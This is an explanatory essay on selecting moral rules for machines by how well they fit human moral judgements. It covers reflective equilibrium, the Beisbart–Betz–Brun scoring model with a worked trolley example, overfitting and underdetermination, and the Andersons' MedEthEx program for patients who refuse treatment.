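# Choosing moral rules for machines by their fit to human moral intuitions

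## What does it mean to choose a machine's moral rules by their fit to intuitions?

Machine ethics is the attempt to build machines that make morally acceptable decisions by following or learning moral principles. Philosophers have disagreed for centuries about which principles are right, and an engineer who has to program a hospital robot cannot wait for them to agree. One approach is to write down several sets of moral principles, compare the verdicts that follow from each with what people already believe about right and wrong, and keep the set that agrees best.

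### The proposal in five steps

1. Write several candidate *rule systems*. A rule system is a set of explicit moral principles that gives a verdict on cases.
2. Collect a *test set*, which is a collection of moral judgements that people make about such cases.
3. Score each rule system for *fit*, meaning how far the verdicts that follow from it match the judgements in the test set.
4. Where a system and a judgement disagree, revise one or the other and score again.
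5. Select the system that fits best.

In an invented example, a robot in a care home brings residents their medicine. When a resident refuses a dose, the robot can accept the refusal or call a nurse, who will try to change the resident's mind. Accepting respects the resident's choice, but calling a nurse may prevent harm. The designers write three rule systems. Under "Always accept", the robot accepts every refusal. Under "Prevent harm", it calls a nurse whenever a missed dose would harm anyone. Under "Check for confusion", it calls a nurse only when the resident is confused and would come to harm. A panel of nurses then judges six refusals.

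| The refusal | Nurses' judgement | Always accept | Prevent harm | Check for confusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear-headed resident, slight harm to self | accept | accept | call | accept |
| Clear-headed resident, grave harm to self | accept | accept | call | accept |
| Confused resident, grave harm to self | call | accept | call | call |
| Confused resident, a vitamin pill, no harm | accept | accept | accept | accept |
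| Clear-headed resident, infection would spread to others | call | accept | call | accept |
| Clear-headed resident, religious reason, slight harm to self | call | accept | call | accept |
| **Matches** | | 3 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

Two systems tie, so the designers cannot choose by score alone. They decide that the nurses are right about the infection, and they add a clause to "Check for confusion" that makes the robot also call a nurse when a refusal endangers someone else. For the religious refusal, they instead point out to the nurses that the panel accepted the same refusal, with the same slight consequences, from a resident who gave no religious reason. The nurses cannot say why religion should count against a patient, and they change their judgement to "accept". "Check for confusion" now matches all six judgements, "Always accept" matches four and "Prevent harm" matches three.

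The designers could instead have kept "Prevent harm" as it was and persuaded the nurses that a robot should fetch help even for a clear-headed resident who is about to come to harm. The nurses would then have changed their first two judgements, and the rule would have matched all six. Someone has to judge whether changing two judgements is a smaller loss than adding a clause to the rule and changing one judgement. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) presents a formal model for comparisons of this sort.

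In *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* (2009), the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson describe a medical dilemma. A patient whose religious beliefs forbid medication refuses an antibiotic, understanding that complications may follow but are unlikely to be severe. Medical ethicists, they report, would tell the doctor to accept the decision. The Andersons then had a computer learn a rule from cases like this one.

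### Why judge rules by cases?

A machine that reasons from moral principles needs them stated precisely enough to run as a program, and no moral theory is both that precise and generally accepted. Anderson and Anderson review familiar objections to two theories. Act utilitarianism, which holds that the right act is the one with the best total consequences, can justify sacrificing one person for the greater good of others. Kant's ethics protects rights but is said to ignore consequences. The Andersons prefer the approach of W. D. Ross, who argued in 1930 that people have several *prima facie duties*, such as keeping promises and avoiding harm, each of which holds unless a weightier duty overrides it in a given case. But Ross relied on intuition to decide which duty is weightier, which is little help to someone programming a robot.

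Writing the missing rules by hand is also hard. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), a survey of 48 ethical machines, points out that a rule a machine must follow strictly has to include every exception, which makes the rule extremely long. Rules also conflict, and designers who want to rank them need a basis for the ranking.

Judgements about cases seem more reliable than theory as a basis for moral rules because people who disagree about theory often agree about what to do. Anderson and Anderson chose medicine for this reason. Doctors, nurses, insurers and hospital ethics boards had pressing problems to resolve, and they reached a consensus on many of them through long discussion of particular cases. Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025) also say in *Computational Machine Ethics* that there is more agreement about specific dilemmas in biomedicine than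 in other areas, but they cite earlier work by the Andersons for the claim, so it is not independent evidence.

If agreement is limited to particular areas, it may be missing where a machine most needs guidance. The Andersons accept this and would probably keep machines out of any activity where ethicists disagree about the right conduct. Tolmeijer and colleagues object to such restrictions because deciding not to act is also a moral decision, and a ban on autonomous cars would allow accidents that the cars could prevent. How serious a drawback this is depends on the machine. The care robot can easily hand a hard case to a nurse, but a skidding car has no one to hand the decision to.

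A machine could also learn from the nurses without being given any rules. Work in the field divides along lines that Colin Allen, Iva Smit and Wendell Wallach drew in 2005. *Top-down* machine ethics turns a moral theory or a written set of rules into a program. *Bottom-up* machine ethics has the machine learn acceptable conduct from examples of human judgement or behaviour. *Hybrid* machine ethics combines the two. A contest of fit is a hybrid because people write the principles, which are then selected by their fit to examples.

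Zhong and colleagues note that learned systems can reach a conclusion in situations their designers never foresaw, which rule-based systems often fail to do, but that people find it difficult to explain or justify how a learned system got there. A machine can act without explicit rules, but the argument for having them is that a nurse can read "call when the resident is confused and would come to harm" and dispute it before anyone switches the robot on.

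### From Rawls's decision procedure to reflective equilibrium

Philosophers tested moral principles against judgements before machine ethics existed. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, the American philosopher John Rawls (1951) asked whether there is a reasonable procedure for deciding between people's competing interests. He compared the task to the study of inductive logic, which looks for the rules that careful inquirers already follow when they weigh evidence. For ethics, he proposed to pick out a class of competent judges, gather the judgements they make under favourable conditions, and look for the principles behind them.

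Rawls called a successful set of principles an *explication*. Anyone competent who consciously applied the principles to the same cases must reach, case by case, the same verdicts that the judges had reached without them. The only evidence against an explication is a considered judgement that it contradicts or for which it yields no verdict. Rawls also asked for simplicity, since a separate principle for each case would fit every judgement trivially.

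Rawls proposed seven principles and tested some of them on the Inquisition. One permits the denial of a person's claim only when there is good evidence that satisfying it would interfere with someone else's. The inquisitors believed that heretics endangered the salvation of others, but no ordinary inductive evidence supports that belief. Under this principle, then, the Inquisition was wrong, a result that matches the settled modern judgement about freedom of thought.

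Matching the judgements was only one of the reasons Rawls gave for accepting a principle. Competent judges should also come to accept it after free discussion, and it should settle disputes that perplexed them before. When it conflicts with some of their judgements, they should be willing to give up those judgements rather than the principle. For example, people often condemn others for character traits that those others could not have chosen to avoid. Shown the rule against such blame, many decide on reflection that the rule is right and that they were wrong. The nurses who changed their minds about the religious refusal did much the same. Rawls did not expect a complete system soon. He thought ethics would have to proceed "piece by piece", with principles for limited areas, which is encouraging for designers of a medicine-delivery robot.

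The classic statement of this two-way movement is in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), a book about inductive reasoning by Nelson Goodman, another American philosopher. Goodman argued that people justify a particular inference by showing that it follows a valid rule, and justify the rule by showing that it yields inferences they accept. He admitted that this is circular but defended it. When a rule and an inference conflict, we amend the rule if we are unwilling to accept the inference, and reject the inference if we are unwilling to amend the rule. Goodman held that agreement between the two is all the justification either needs.

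Rawls named the end state *reflective equilibrium* in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person reaches it when their principles and judgements agree after each has been revised in light of the other. The philosophers Baumberger and Brun also describe the method as a process of adjustment that ends in agreement, and they trace it to both Goodman and Rawls. The Andersons credit the idea to Rawls's 1951 paper, which is a little early. That paper treats judgements mainly as data and lists a principle's power to overturn them as the last of four tests. By 1971, Rawls called even a person's firmest convictions "provisional fixed points".

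Narrow and wide reflective equilibrium differ in how much a person may revise. In a *narrow* reflective equilibrium, a person fits principles to the judgements they started with and corrects only a few irregularities. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* compares the result to a grammar, which describes what a speaker already knows how to do. Like a grammar, the result also covers new cases, so once the designers have a rule from six refusals, the robot can apply it to a seventh that no nurse has judged. In a *wide* reflective equilibrium, the person also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories from outside ethics, and may revise any judgement. The robot's designers would have to consider theories of valid consent, for example, and medical findings on how confusion affects choice.

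The narrow version is much easier to program because its inputs are finite lists of rules and judgements. But moral philosophers are interested in it mainly as a contrast to the wide version, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, because it does little more than tidy up opinions. The same entry calls the pure wide version "impossibly demanding", because nobody can survey every principle and every argument. A practical contest has to settle somewhere between the two, and the more argument it allows at the revision step, the more the outcome depends on the people revising and the less it depends on the score.

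Rawls's interpreters also disagree about what the method is for. *Rawls' Concept of Reflective Equilibrium and Its Original Function* contrasts Rawls's partly psychological account of wide reflective equilibrium with the deliberately non-psychological account of Norman Daniels, his most influential interpreter. An accurate description of a nurse's moral sense would be useful, but it would not by itself give anyone a reason to build that moral sense into a robot.

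### Intuitions and considered judgements

Moral intuitions differ from considered judgements, though people in this debate often use the terms interchangeably. A *moral intuition* is a moral judgement that seems true to a person at once, without being inferred from other beliefs. A *considered judgement* is a moral judgement that a person makes with confidence and under good conditions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, considered judgements need not be immediate. A nurse may reach one after an hour with a patient's notes. They can also be general, such as "no one should force treatment on a competent adult". An intuition may not qualify as a considered judgement if it is formed under poor conditions, for instance by an exhausted nurse in the middle of a quarrel with the patient.

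In 1951 Rawls required considered judgements to be "intuitive" in a sense of his own. The judge could first inquire into the facts at length, but could not reach a verdict by consciously and systematically applying ethical principles, because such a verdict cannot fairly test those principles. If the nurses accept refusals only because they are following the care home's written code, a rule system copied from the code will fit their answers perfectly, but the designers will have learned nothing about whether the code is any good.

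### A recent statement: the ethics calculator

Sean Sweeney, who posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum as sweenesm, has stated the aim plainly. By 2024 he was writing an "ethics calculator", a program meant to keep a future artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do most intellectual work, within ethical bounds. The program lists the ways an action can create or destroy value, including deaths, pain, violated rights and damaged self-esteem, gives each a numerical weight, and recommends the option with the best total. Sweeney set the weights by intuition and planned to adjust them over a wide range of situations until no recommendation seemed "crazy". One such recommendation would be that a self-driving car always kill its passenger to spare a pedestrian, even one who had jumped into traffic on purpose.

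*How to Give Coming AGI's the Best Chance of Figuring Out Ethics* (Sweeney, 2024) turns this private tinkering into something close to the five steps. It proposes that people write as many alternative ethical frameworks as they can, along with arguments against them. It also proposes that experts compile ethical intuitions and rank them by how strongly they are held, because it expects that the first AGI will probably have none of its own. In one suggested prompt, the user then asks the machine for a consistent form of utilitarianism that violates no intuition in the philosophical literature, or as few as possible.

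The essay concedes that there may be no ethical framework that is consistent, to a mathematical standard, with people's critically examined intuitions. If so, every candidate will violate some intuition, and the method can only find the framework that fits least badly. The choice then depends mostly on how people rank their intuitions, because one framework may violate a single strong intuition while another violates five weak ones.

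### What decides whether the proposal is any good

Fitting rules to intuitions may not produce a single answer. The six refusals allowed two perfect fits, depending on what the designers chose to revise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls granted that one person may have no unique equilibrium and that the course of reflection may affect where they end up. People who start from different judgements may end up even further apart.

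A competition between moral rules can settle on a bad one. If all the nurses on the panel had shared the prejudice against religious refusals, they would have agreed quickly, and the robot would have applied a prejudiced rule everywhere it worked. The philosopher Richard Brandt made the general objection in 1979 that a person's firm initial belief in a moral claim is no reason to think the claim credible. Defenders of the method have to give such a reason or show that revision can make up for poor initial beliefs.

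Fit also depends on whose intuitions are used and which cases are tested. The designers asked nurses, and residents or their families might have answered differently about the same six refusals. Somebody also chose which refusals to include, and if none had involved an infectious patient, "Check for confusion" would have passed without its extra clause. In the ethics calculator, Sweeney wrote the framework, set the weights and judged which results were crazy, so a good fit there would mainly show that the framework matches Sweeney's own intuitions.

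## How is a system of rules scored against moral judgements?

The care-home designers used the simplest score, a count of matches. If some judgements matter more than others, each can carry a weight, and the score becomes the weight of the matched judgements divided by the total weight. Weights can break a tie, such as the first one between "Prevent harm" and "Check for confusion", which each matched four judgements out of six. If the designers give the infection case a weight of 3 and every other case a weight of 1, "Prevent harm" scores 6/8 and "Check for confusion" scores 4/8.

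A score of this kind is not enough on its own, because a system with a separate principle for each case would get full marks. Rawls asked for simplicity for this reason. A list of the six refusals with the nurses' verdicts would match all six, but it would have no entry for the robot to use when a seventh resident refused a dose.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that principles, unlike judgements, necessarily cover more than one case. This definition rules out only the crudest lists. The rule "Accept every refusal, except one made on a Tuesday by a resident with an infection" covers many cases, but its exception was written to fit just one of them.

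### Overfitting, simplicity and held-out cases

Statisticians call this problem *overfitting*. A model overfits when it fits its data so closely that it reproduces their errors and chance variation, and so predicts new data badly. A curve with enough adjustable terms can pass through every point on a graph, but a straight line that narrowly misses most of them will often predict the next point better.

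The philosopher Audrey Powers, in *Moral Overfitting*, argues that moral philosophers run the same risk. Each of their data points pairs a description of a case with the verdict they expect a theory to give. When a theory gives a different verdict, they usually change the theory. Powers points to the trolley problem, a family of thought experiments about when someone may kill one person to save five. The index of one book by the philosopher Frances Kamm lists 25 trolley cases, many with further variations.

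Powers also gives the historical example of Immanuel Kant's principle that one must never treat a person merely as a means. The principle applies to women and men alike, so it appears to imply that the unequal marriages of Kant's time were wrong. People around Kant thought such marriages unremarkable, and Kant allowed for them by asserting that the husband was superior. Powers does not claim to know how Kant reasoned. But the extra premise matches one more common judgement while producing bad verdicts elsewhere, because it would also excuse unequal incomes and women's exclusion from public life. The care-home designers were similarly tempted to add a clause telling the robot to call a nurse about every religious refusal. The clause would have matched one more of the nurses' original judgements, but it would then have applied to every religious resident in the home.

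Scientists often guard against overfitting by holding some data back. The designers could collect fifty judgements, write their rules using forty, and check the rules against the other ten. Powers doubts that this will work in ethics, because it is unclear which judgements to hold back and there may not be enough good ones to spare. Bad predictions are also harder to recognise in ethics. Anyone can see that a forecast of clouds was wrong by looking at the sky, but nobody can check by observation whether one should turn the trolley.

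The shortage of data is less serious for a care robot than for moral philosophy in general, since nurses can easily judge more refusals. But it is still hard to recognise a bad prediction, because the held-back judgements come from the same nurses as the rest. Testing a rule on those ten judgements can reveal that someone tailored it to accidents in the first forty, but not that it reproduces a prejudice all the nurses share, because the prejudice will appear in the last ten too. The designers must also record the ten judgements in advance and leave them unchanged, because a rule can hardly fail if the nurses may revise a judgement after seeing what the rule implies.

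The other common safeguard is to prefer simple models. Powers accepts simplicity only as a tiebreaker between moral models that are equal in every other relevant respect. If the only other respect were the number of matched judgements, the list would always win and the tiebreaker would never apply. Powers avoids this by counting other virtues, such as explanatory power, but concedes that it is not obvious how to weigh them against complexity. Designers who compare rule systems have to decide how many matches they would give up for a simpler rule.

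### A score with three parts

Beisbart, Betz and Brun, in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, propose a formula for this trade-off. Their model has four ingredients:

- **Sentences.** The model starts from a fixed pool of sentences about a topic, together with the negation of each. N is the number of sentences, counting a sentence and its negation as one.
- **Arguments.** A fixed set of deductively valid arguments connects the sentences.
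- **Commitments.** These are the sentences that a person accepts at a given moment. The starting commitments play the part of the test set. A person never accepts both a sentence and its negation, but may hold commitments that conflict in less obvious ways.
- **Theory.** A theory is a consistent set of sentences from the pool, which serve as its principles. It plays the part of the rule system. Its *content* is everything that follows from the principles, including the principles themselves.

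The total score of a theory and a set of commitments is

Z = αA·A + αS·S + αF·F

where A is fit (which the paper calls "account"), S is systematicity and F is faithfulness. Fit is high when the theory's content agrees with the person's commitments. Systematicity is high when a few principles have many consequences. Faithfulness is high when the person's current commitments stay close to the starting ones. The three α's are weights, none of them negative, that add up to 1.

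The paper's appendix defines the three measures as follows:

A = 1 − (DA / N)²

S = 1 − ((p − 1) / c)²

F = 1 − (DF / N)²

Here p is the number of principles in the theory and c is the number of sentences in its content. A theory with no principles gets an S of 0. DA is the distance between the current commitments and the theory's content, and DF is the distance between the starting commitments and the current ones. Each distance is the sum of the penalties for each sentence in the pool.

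| For each sentence | Penalty in DA (commitments against theory) | Penalty in DF (starting against current commitments) |
|---|---|---|
| The two sets contradict each other | 1 | 1 |
| The first set settles the sentence, the second leaves it open | 1 | 1 |
| The first set leaves the sentence open, the second settles it | 0.3 | 0 |
| Both agree, or both leave it open | 0 | 0 |

The penalty of 0.3 applies when a theory implies something the person has not yet accepted, which gives the person a mild incentive to accept it. Faithfulness has no such penalty because Beisbart and colleagues see no harm in a person acquiring new commitments, as long as the person keeps the old ones.

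Because the distances are squared, each mismatch lowers the fit by more than the one before. With four sentences, the first failure lowers it by 0.0625, the second by a further 0.1875 and the third by a further 0.3125. Under a plain count of matches, each failure would lower it by 0.25. The squared formula therefore makes it easier to give up a single judgement for a neater theory.

### Revising the rules and the judgements in turn

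The model also specifies how a person should move from their starting commitments to a better position:

1. Keep the commitments fixed and adopt the theory that gives the highest Z.
2. Keep that theory fixed and adopt the commitments that give the highest Z.
3. Repeat both steps until neither changes anything.

If several options tie for the highest score, the person keeps the current one if it is among them and otherwise picks one at random. Faithfulness is always measured against the starting commitments, so drifting away from them in small steps still reduces faithfulness.

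This process always ends, because each change raises Z, so the person can never return to an earlier position, and a finite pool allows only finitely many positions. But it may end before reaching the best position, because each step changes only the theory or only the commitments, and sometimes a higher score requires changing both at once. When Beisbart and colleagues ran the process from 500 random sets of starting commitments on a small example with seven sentences, it reached a position with the highest possible score in 95% of cases. When they varied the weights at random instead, it did so in 88%.

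### The trolley example, worked through

Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, illustrates the model with four sentences about killing one person to save five:

- **s1:** A judge must not frame and execute an innocent person to stop rioters from killing five hostages.
- **s2:** A bystander may switch a runaway trolley onto another track, where it will kill one workman instead of five.
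- **s3:** A bystander must not push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path to save the five.
- **s4:** A person must let five people die if the only way to save them is to kill someone else.

The first three sentences are judgements about cases, and the fourth is a general principle that implies s1 and s3 and contradicts s2. All four come from Tanja Rechnitzer's reconstruction of a 2008 article in which Judith Jarvis Thomson reversed her earlier view that the bystander may turn the trolley.

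Suppose a person starts by accepting s1, s2 and s3, and has no opinion about s4. Two of the available theories are the single principle s4 and a list of the three starting judgements. Freivogel weights fit at 0.55, systematicity at 0.35 and faithfulness at 0.10.

The commitments stay fixed in the first step. The single principle contradicts s2 (a penalty of 1) and settles s4, on which the person has no opinion (a penalty of 0.3), so its fit is 1 − (1.3/4)² = 0.894. Its systematicity is 1 because it has only one principle, and faithfulness is 1 because nothing has changed yet. The total is 0.942. The list implies that s4 is false, since s4 contradicts s2, but the person has not yet drawn that conclusion, so the list's fit is 1 − (0.3/4)² = 0.994. It needs three principles for a content of four sentences, which lowers its systematicity to 1 − (2/4)² = 0.75 and its total to 0.909. No other theory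 scores higher than the single principle, so the person adopts it.

In the second step the theory stays fixed and the person reconsiders the judgements. Accepting s4 does not reduce faithfulness, because the person had no opinion about it. But the theory contradicts s2, the judgement about the switch. The total score is 0.966 if the person keeps s2, 0.991 if the person suspends judgement about it, and 0.994 if the person decides that the bystander must not turn the trolley. Dropping a judgement and reversing it reduce faithfulness equally, but reversing it improves the fit. In this model, therefore, a person who gives up a judgement that the theory contradicts always scores higher by adopting the opposite view than by suspending judgement.

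Another round changes nothing, so the process ends with the same result Freivogel reports. For a fair comparison, the list should also have commitments that suit it, meaning its holder explicitly rejects s4.

| | One principle (s4) | List of three judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Final commitments | s1, not s2, s3, s4 | s1, s2, s3, not s4 |
| Fit (weight 0.55) | 1 | 1 |
| Systematicity (weight 0.35) | 1 | 0.75 |
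| Faithfulness (weight 0.10) | 0.9375 | 1 |
| **Total Z** | **0.99375** | **0.9125** |

If the list's holder keeps only the three starting judgements and never rejects s4, the list's total stays at 0.9094.

Both positions fit perfectly in the end, so the outcome depends on the other two measures. The single principle loses 0.10 × 0.0625 = 0.00625 for abandoning one judgement. The list loses 0.35 × 0.25 = 0.0875 for being unsystematic, fourteen times as much. For any weights, the single principle's lead over the list in the table is

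0.25·αS − 0.0625·αF

and the list overtakes it when αF is more than four times αS. If the weight on fit stays at 0.55, this happens once faithfulness weighs more than 0.36 and systematicity less than 0.09.

In this calculation, the ratio between two weights thus determines whether the person should keep believing that the bystander may turn the trolley. How sure the person was has no effect, because Beisbart and colleagues left out weights on individual commitments to keep the model simple. They say that such weights would be easy to add.

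### Where the weights come from

Neither paper derives its weights from a view about ethics. Freivogel searched many combinations of weights for one that often leads to a *full* equilibrium, a position with the highest possible score in which the theory's content exactly matches the commitments. That is a sensible way to study the model, but it does not show that a person ought to care more about systematicity than about keeping their judgements. Beisbart and colleagues use 0.35 for fit, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness in their own examples. With those weights, the list of trolley judgements scores 0.8625, which puts it further behind.

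The paper suggests several ways to set the weights. Supporters of reflective equilibrium could look for the weights that give the most plausible results and treat them as part of the method. The weights could also vary with the topic, or each person could choose their own. The first option is awkward for choosing between moral rules, because the designers would be tuning the scoring formula until it favoured results they already found plausible. The paper acknowledges that if people chose their own weights, the method would give little specific advice and might seem arbitrary.

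The choice of weights also bears on the complaint that reflective equilibrium is too conservative because it lets people keep whatever they started with. Beisbart and colleagues reply that how conservative it is depends on the weight given to faithfulness. They are right, but their reply doesn't settle how much weight a starting judgement deserves.

Designers do not always need exact weights. Beisbart and colleagues prove that if two sets of weights produce the same best positions, every mixture of the two produces them as well. A designer can therefore test a few extreme sets of weights and, if the best positions are the same each time, rely on them for all the weights in between. The proof applies to one pool of sentences and one set of starting commitments at a time. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, a later numerical study of the model and three variants, found that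 none of the four was best overall and that their behaviour depends crucially on the weights and the size of the sentence pool. Weights that work well for four sentences about trolleys may therefore work badly for forty about medicine.

### Several systems can fit the same judgements

Even with fixed weights, the judgements in a test set may fit more than one rule system equally well. Under the revised "Check for confusion", which matched all six judgements, the robot calls a nurse when a confused resident would come to harm, or when a refusal endangers someone else. If "harm" is replaced with "grave harm", the rule still matches all six, because the only confused residents in the test set faced either grave harm or none. The two versions differ for a confused resident who would suffer slightly, a case no nurse has judged. Both have the same number of clauses, so neither is obviously simpler.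 Philosophers call this *underdetermination*, meaning that the evidence is compatible with several theories that differ on other cases.

In one example from Beisbart and colleagues' formal model, a person accepts five sentences. One principle implies three of them and contradicts a fourth. A second principle, inconsistent with the first, also implies three and contradicts one, but not the same ones. The positions built on the two principles tie for the highest score, and which one the person reaches depends on a random choice early in the process.

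The designers can ask the nurses about slight harm, which settles that disagreement, but other cases will remain unjudged. Luca Rivelli, a philosopher at the University of Padua, drew a broader conclusion at IACAP/AISB's *Joint Conference on Philosophy of Computing and AI* (2025). Rivelli's "ethical no-free-lunch principle" holds that no machine can learn an ethics from data alone, because people must make ethical choices at some point in the process. Rivelli offers three arguments and treats each as sufficient by itself:

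- **From "is" to "ought".** David Hume observed that no description of how things are implies how they ought to be. Records of what people do are descriptions, and so, for a machine that learns patterns of text, are books about ethics. Someone has to add the premise that the machine should follow them.
- **No free lunch.** According to theorems that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, no learning method is better than any other when one averages over all possible problems. A method succeeds only because its built-in assumptions suit the problem at hand, and people choose those assumptions.
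- **From "ought" to "is".** To apply an abstract norm in a real situation, one has to take account of what the people affected by it claim and need.

The second argument bears most directly on underdetermination. Suppose that four refusals remain unjudged and the correct response to each is either "accept" or "call". Any rule, whether a simple principle or a series of coin tosses, gets an average of two of the four right across the sixteen possible sets of correct responses. Success on the first six refusals does not change this average. A rule can do better only if the remaining cases resemble the earlier ones in some respect, and we cannot tell from the data which resemblances matter.

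Rivelli adds that choosing between technical assumptions can also be an ethical choice. Suppose a hospital's software flags a patient as high-risk only when it estimates the probability at 0.80 or more. This high threshold saves money by avoiding false alarms, but it misses more patients with subtle early symptoms. The weight on systematicity is the same kind of assumption. A high weight favours rules with few exceptions, and some residents will be worse off because the robot's rule made no exception for them.

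However, the argument is a weaker objection to the contest between rule systems than its name suggests. It concerns machines that learn an ethics from data without human guidance, whereas in the contest people write the rules, choose the cases and set the weights. Rivelli says that the principle is trivially true when people give a machine its ethical rules directly. The designers can therefore accept the whole argument and continue with the contest.

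The theorems concern an average over every conceivable problem, including those in which the correct verdict depends on an irrelevant detail such as the colour of the resident's slippers, so they also do not imply that all the rules that fit the data are equally good. Nurses tend to treat similar refusals alike, and where they do, a rule that generalises from similar cases will predict their judgements about new ones better than chance. The designers can test this with held-out cases, but they cannot establish, without a further assumption, that the pattern will continue in a kind of case that no nurse has considered. This is the problem of induction, which Rivelli also mentions and which applies to weather forecasting too.

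### Is raising a score the same as reflecting?

One complaint about the formal model is that it requires too much calculation. People revising their moral views do not normally search for the highest value of a formula, and neither Goodman nor Rawls described such a search. A person can accept, reject or leave open each sentence in the pool, so seven sentences allow 2,186 different non-empty sets of commitments. Freivogel notes that a realistic application can easily involve more than a hundred sentences, which would allow more than 10⁴⁷ sets, too many for any person or computer to compare.

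Beisbart and colleagues reply that their model has two separable parts, one that defines how good a position is and one that describes how to reach a good position. Anyone who finds the second part unrealistic can replace it and keep the first. They suggest, for instance, a rule that lets a person change at most one commitment at a time. In the trolley example, the person then reverses the judgement about the switch before accepting s4, and ends up in the same position. Among the variants in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, LinearLocalRE, which searches only nearby positions at each step, did best at producing consistent commitments.

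On one view, a person's moral beliefs are justified if they form a high-scoring position, however the person reached them. On another, the person must have followed the right procedure, for example by considering objections. Beisbart and colleagues mostly take the first view, though they say that requirements about the process could be added to the definition of an equilibrium. In the care robot example, a computer might find a rule and a set of revised judgements that score very well together, but the revised judgements would not be the nurses' own unless the nurses had thought the revisions through.

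A harder problem for the model is that reflection often produces new ideas, but the pool of sentences is fixed from the start. Many people who think about the trolley cases look for a difference between switching the trolley and pushing the man, rather than choosing between s2 and s4. Suppose someone proposes a fifth sentence: "One may redirect an existing threat towards fewer people, but may not otherwise kill one person to save five." It implies all three starting judgements and contradicts s4. If the designers add it to the pool, a theory with this sentence as its only principle scores a perfect 1, and the theory that consists of s4 scores 0.996. The person can then keep the judgement about the switch after all.

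But the formula gives the same perfect score to a sentence that only restates the original list. Suppose the fifth sentence is "s1, s2 and s3 are all true". It counts as a single principle with maximum systematicity. The model treats sentences as units without internal structure, so its arithmetic cannot distinguish a real moral distinction from a list joined with "and". Beisbart and colleagues acknowledge that their measure ignores how complicated each principle is, and they propose keeping complicated principles out of the pool. Someone therefore has to judge, before scoring begins, which sentences are principles and which are just lists.

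## What rules have machines learned from experts' verdicts?

A program that searches for moral rules could return a list of its training cases unless the form of a rule is set in advance. Researchers who have built such programs therefore set the form themselves and had the program fill in the details from experts' verdicts.

Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson's first program, Jeremy, did no learning. It applies Jeremy Bentham's hedonistic act utilitarianism, on which the right act is the one that brings the most net pleasure. The user rates the pleasure that each action would bring each person, from 2 down to −2, and its likelihood, as 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. The program multiplies the two numbers, adds up the results for everyone affected and recommends the action with the highest total. In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) wanted a theory that was consistent,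 complete, practical and in agreement with expert ethicists' intuitions. Bentham's theory did not agree with those intuitions, since it can justify sacrificing one person for the good of others.

### MedEthEx: a rule from four patients

Anderson and colleagues turned instead to W. D. Ross's theory of prima facie duties, which lists seven: keeping promises, making amends for wrongs, returning favours, treating people as they deserve, doing good, avoiding harm and improving oneself. Because Ross left conflicts between duties to intuition, they worried that people could justify whatever they liked by claiming that the duty that suited them mattered most. They built MedEthEx to learn from experts' verdicts a procedure for resolving such conflicts.

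MedEthEx handles one dilemma, in which a competent adult refuses a treatment that a health worker has recommended. The worker can accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Three duties bear on the choice: avoiding harm, doing good and respecting the patient's autonomy. A refusal is fully autonomous if the patient understands the situation and is free of outside pressure and of inner obstacles such as pain or irrational fear.

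The program learns in four steps:

1. **Score both actions on each duty.** An action scores +2 for avoiding harm if it will probably prevent severe harm, +1 if it will prevent some harm, and −1 or −2 if it will let that harm happen. The scores for doing good work in the same way, but concern the patient's quality of life. On autonomy, trying again always scores −1. Accepting scores +2 if the refusal is fully autonomous and +1 if it is not.
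2. **Subtract.** The program takes the scores of the action the experts chose and subtracts the scores of the other action. A positive difference means that the duty favours the experts' choice.
3. **Add the reverse.** Swapping the two actions turns each correct example into an incorrect one.
4. **Search for a rule.** The rule must cover every correct example and no incorrect one.

The last step uses *inductive logic programming*, a form of machine learning that searches for logical rules to account for a set of examples. The program trained on four patients. The experts' verdicts came from a book by the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the project's own ethicist.

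| Patient | Verdict | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses an antibiotic on long-held religious grounds and will probably die | accept | −4 | −4 | +3 |
| Refuses medicine that would ease the symptoms of a virus, because of a false rumour | accept | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Refuses chemotherapy that would give a few more months, in the false belief that the cancer is gone | try again | +2 | +2 | −2 |
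| Refuses safe surgery on a disfiguring growth, apparently out of depression | try again | 0 | +4 | −2 |

MedEthEx learned four clauses from these examples. One action is preferable to another if the differences in its favour meet every minimum in at least one row.

| Clause | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | any | any | +3 |
| B | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| C | +1 | any | −2 |
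| D | any | +3 | −2 |

Under this rule, the health worker should try again if the patient's refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow any harm or deprive the patient of a large benefit. Otherwise, the worker should accept the refusal.

Suppose a new patient refuses a blood-pressure tablet because of a false rumour. Going without it will probably do some harm, but taking it will not make daily life any better. Trying again to persuade the patient scores +1 for avoiding harm, 0 for doing good and −1 for autonomy, while accepting the refusal scores −1, 0 and +1. Subtracting the second set of scores from the first gives +2, 0 and −2, which satisfies clause C. The reverse subtraction gives −2, 0 and +2, which satisfies no clause, so the health worker should try again.

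With three levels of harm, three levels of benefit and two kinds of refusal, the dilemma has only 18 possible cases. The learned rule gave the right answer in all of them, including the 14 on which the program had not trained. But 12 of those 14 were easy. If a health worker should accept a fully autonomous refusal that will probably kill the patient, the worker should also accept every fully autonomous refusal with less at stake, which settles eight cases. Similar comparisons with the other three patients settle four more. The remaining two cases required extrapolation. In both, the refusal is not fully autonomous and the patient could be harmed but has no benefit at stake, as with the blood-pressure tablet. The program extended clause C to cover them because it favours clauses that restrict as few duties as possible. Both answers were right, but two cases are very little evidence that the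 method generalises.

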